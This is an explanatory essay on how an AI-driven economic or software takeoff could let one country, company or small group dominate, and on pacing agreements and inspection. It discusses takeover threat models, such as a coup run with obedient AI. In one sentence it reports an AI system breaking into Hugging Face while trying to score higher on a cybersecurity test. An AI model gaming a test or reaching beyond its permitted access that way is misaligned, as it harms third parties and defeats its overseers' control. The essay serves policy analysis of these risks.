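The two agreed more about manufacturing than the title *Total Nano Domination* suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that countries would approach full closure gradually, and that when one reached it, others would be close behind and all would still have nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe in a gradual path where nobody gained a sudden advantage, mainly because designing and debugging new products would take so much work.

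Suppose a partially closed project makes 95 per cent of its inputs and buys the rest, at first needing 0.1 per cent of the world's supply of the inputs it buys. If the project doubles every year and that supply grows by 3 per cent a year, it will need the entire supply after about ten and a half years, when it is more than 1,300 times its original size. Dependence on trade therefore wouldn't limit its growth for about a decade, provided that suppliers keep selling. If they stop, the project runs short immediately, even though it buys only 5 per cent of its inputs.

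AI development so far fits Hanson's account better. Leading companies rely on outside investors, on TSMC's chip plants and on ASML's machines, and they copy one another's methods. Yudkowsky's account fits a software intelligence explosion better, because a company that already has its chips could improve its AI for months with little more outside help. A commenter on *Singletons Rule OK*, another post from the debate, suggested that the two men were describing different periods, and that one group might come to dominate only some time after the new technology first appears.

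Even if Hanson is right, trade might not protect people. Yudkowsky warned in the comments on his post that several AI projects could advance at the same pace, trade improvements with one another and reach a compromise that left humans out.

### Software-led and industry-led takeoff

Who could stop the expansion depends on which feedback loop drives takeoff. If the software loop drives it, control belongs to whoever owns the most chips and has the best algorithms when the acceleration starts. Forethought thinks a software-driven takeoff would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing and most of the leading developers. One company might get far ahead of the rest.

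If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have some control, because their companies make the chips or the equipment. If it needs many more chip plants, power stations and mines, control spreads across much of the world's industry. Forethought expects this path to favour countries with heavy industry and permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and perhaps authoritarian countries in general.

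A software-led takeoff would also be harder to see. Satellites can photograph a chip plant during the years it takes to build, but research can speed up inside an existing data centre with little visible change outside. In November 2026, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, a finding from METR's study of how far AI has automated research within the company. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, treats the study as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away.

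An industry-led takeoff would be slower and spread across many countries, giving governments more time to react and more points at which to intervene. It wouldn't necessarily be easier to stop, though, because far more parties would have to agree.

The two kinds of takeoff could also follow one another. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes American AI instructing German workers on how to build robots in German factories. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so the robots would be too. The German firms might keep most of the profit if several American companies competed to sell the AI, but a single American company could charge a monopoly price and take most of it.

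### What a head start is worth

If two countries are the same size and their automated economies double at the same rate, the one that starts first leads by a factor of

2^(head start / doubling time).

If doubling takes one year, a two-year head start produces a lead of a factor of 4, which is Binder's figure. The same head start produces a factor of about 6.3 if doubling takes nine months, and a factor of 2 if it takes two years.

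An early lead would be smaller because growth would be slower in the first few years. In the fastest version of Binder's transition model, when the leader reaches eight times its original energy output, a follower two years behind would have reached about 2.6 times, putting the leader ahead by a factor of about three. Countries also start with different amounts of industry, so a leader that began with a quarter of its rival's would only draw level after a fourfold gain.

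Current leads in AI are shorter than two years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With annual doubling, a lead of that length would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

With a constant doubling time, the ratio between the two countries never changes once both are growing at full speed. If growth accelerates with size, the ratio increases. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

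*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the speed. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1 and set *k* at 0.05. After eight years, they produce 10 and 1.7, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 6. After nine years, it is 11. The formula reaches infinity for the larger country in year ten, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

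**Trade** changes which economies we should compare. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so if the other 75 per cent traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and could outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. The United States alone could get there if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give it 73 per cent.)

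A leader that cut off trade would reduce its own output, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's example, a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output and might recover within a few doublings. It could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get trade terms that preserve its lead.

Forethought finds copying the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to make discoveries, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart, train a model on the leader's outputs or hire its engineers. Japan and China caught up this way in the 20th century. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Forethought thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, most plausibly by a bloc that wanted to outgrow authoritarian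 countries or by a small group that had seized power.

**Pre-emption** could end the lead before it became large. A country that expects its rival to produce four times as much in two years has a reason to sabotage, blockade or attack it while the two are still equal. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia was a year away from self-replicating factories. Nuclear weapons would make attacking the leader extremely dangerous, but they would also let a country with a quarter of the leader's industry deter an invasion, so a fourfold lead in production would not give the leader four times the power. Pre-emption also depends on rivals seeing the lead coming, and they are much more likely to notice a thousand new factories than a better algorithm.

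If a lead survived all this, the leader might be able to make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought suggests that a temporarily dominant country could claim most of the rest by expanding into space first. Countries that later caught up in technology would find those resources already taken.

### Could one company do it?

Forethought applies the same reasoning to a company with a monopoly on leading AI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and then had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to match the rest of the world's, since 2^9 is 512. With annual doubling, that would take almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything.

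Forethought at first thought monthly doubling soon after AGI was unlikely. It later judged this more plausible, because a company that had just gone through a software intelligence explosion would have far more capable AI than the first AGI. The company would still have to avoid antitrust action and a government takeover while building industrial capacity that any government would recognise as a military threat. In the early stages, officials could stop the expansion by refusing a permit or a power connection.

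### Why restraint may not last

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one. If one American state bans the robots, companies will build in the next state, which will collect the profits. If the United States bans them and China doesn't, China will soon have far more industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. Countries would always be tempted to break the ban, because one that did would be vastly richer within a few years.

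Binder writes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere". That argument is strongest once closure is nearly complete. For now, only a country that can get advanced chips could build one, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. While that is true, a few governments can prevent any country from building an automated economy. Their control will weaken if other countries learn to make the machines, or if better software reduces the number of chips needed.

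The pressure to race also depends on how easily followers can catch up. A country loses little by waiting a year if it can then copy what the leader learned. But if growth accelerates and the leader can keep its methods secret, a country that waits might never catch up. A government that believes in strong acceleration therefore has the most reason to race, even though it also has the most to fear from one.

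Binder also worries about what governments would do to their own citizens. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder thinks this is part of why rulers became accountable to them. With automated industry and weapons, rulers would no longer need people for either. Binder compares this to oil states, whose rulers can already ignore the population. Leontief, whose method Binder uses, expected human workers to become surplus, as horses did when engines replaced them.

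Oil states show that this is a danger but not a certainty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegian governments still depend on civil servants, police officers and soldiers, who could refuse an illegal order. Forethought describes a scenario in which a small group stages a coup and then uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Nobody in that country would be in a position to refuse, so laws about whom government AI obeys would have to be in place before AI replaced the officials.

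The same automation would let a small country with plenty of raw materials field more firepower than a much more populous one. Binder thinks the constraints on using automation well are political. Within about a decade of full automation, the machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American, if whoever controlled them chose to.

### Agreements

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, including that the request is naive about China and that the companies could in theory stop the work themselves.

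Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI labs might not slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff, and the technology arrives at nearly the same time anyway. An account of one pause proposal by Fudan University gives this as the reason for making a pause conditional. Laboratories in several countries would stop together, and only if each could verify that the others had stopped.

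Companies have briefly slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused its model training in July after an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether companies should make these decisions at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow.

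Arms control offers a partial model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has compared a possible agreement to the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, without giving much detail. Inspectors can't count algorithms the way they could count missiles, so an AI agreement would have to rely on things that are easier to find.

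Chips and power are the obvious things to monitor. Inspectors could trace ASML's 180-ton machines to the plants that use them, and the chips from those plants to data centres. A site with 100,000 AI chips draws about 150 megawatts, based on Binder's figure of 12 kilowatts for an eight-chip server. Its owner would struggle to hide the power lines. In an industrial explosion, inspectors could also look for chip plants, transformer factories and power stations under construction, most of which take a year or more to build.

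How often inspectors need to check a country depends on how quickly its automated economy doubles. If the country breaks the agreement and inspectors find out three months later, that economy will have grown by 19 per cent with annual doubling, or to eight times its size with monthly doubling. An agreement is therefore much easier to enforce before growth becomes very fast.

Inspection also gets harder as software improves. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, after five years about 1,000 chips could train a model that takes 100,000 now. They would draw 1.5 megawatts and fit in an ordinary warehouse. Power meters can't show whether chips are serving customers or running experiments, so an agreement to limit research would need inspectors inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes requiring companies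 to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments might regulate AI at home before agreeing to a treaty, although the group's scenario for an international slowdown puts the treaty first. Domestic rules are quicker to pass, and an American government that had already learned to monitor its own companies could show China how monitoring would work.

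### Shared ownership

Agreements to slow down don't settle who will own the machines. If people lose their wages and own no capital, they will depend entirely on those who do. Shares in the automated economy would give them an income, and voting shares would give them some control over how much of its output goes into further expansion. A foreign government that owned part of the leader's factories would also have less to gain from attacking them.

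Shared ownership depends on somebody enforcing it. A government that needs neither workers nor soldiers could cancel its citizens' shares, just as it could ignore their votes. Foreign owners would be in a stronger position if their countries made something the factories needed, such as chip-printing machines. Countries could preserve this dependence by agreeing that none would build the whole supply chain at home. They would all give up some efficiency and security of supply, and any member could withhold its products from the others over an unrelated dispute.

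Shared ownership could also weaken restraint, because citizens and governments that earned money from every new factory would have a reason to support building more.

### What a pause buys in 2026

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

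In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The delay is much larger for Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up almost half its lead to gain the world a few days. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although the estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with the extra time, such as better security, which could matter a great deal if it prevented the theft of a dangerous model.

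Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table shows the median delays Lifland reports for AI research and white-collar work. It also shows the delays to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated with the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

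| Waiting period | Until AI does all AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A waiting period gains more time than delaying a single training run because it applies to every new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The estimates also assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff. For the longer period, Lifland assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei had hoped in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would fall well short of that.

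Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much AI development needs to slow down. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because AI could do so much good. He thinks companies can make the risks very small by building carefully and somewhat more slowly. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

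Jurkovic puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down, and thinks avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic sees the AI companies and the state of California as the most promising places to seek either, and would turn to the federal government if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach. On that timetable, people would have to decide whether to slow down while AI still depended on human workers for nearly everything physical.
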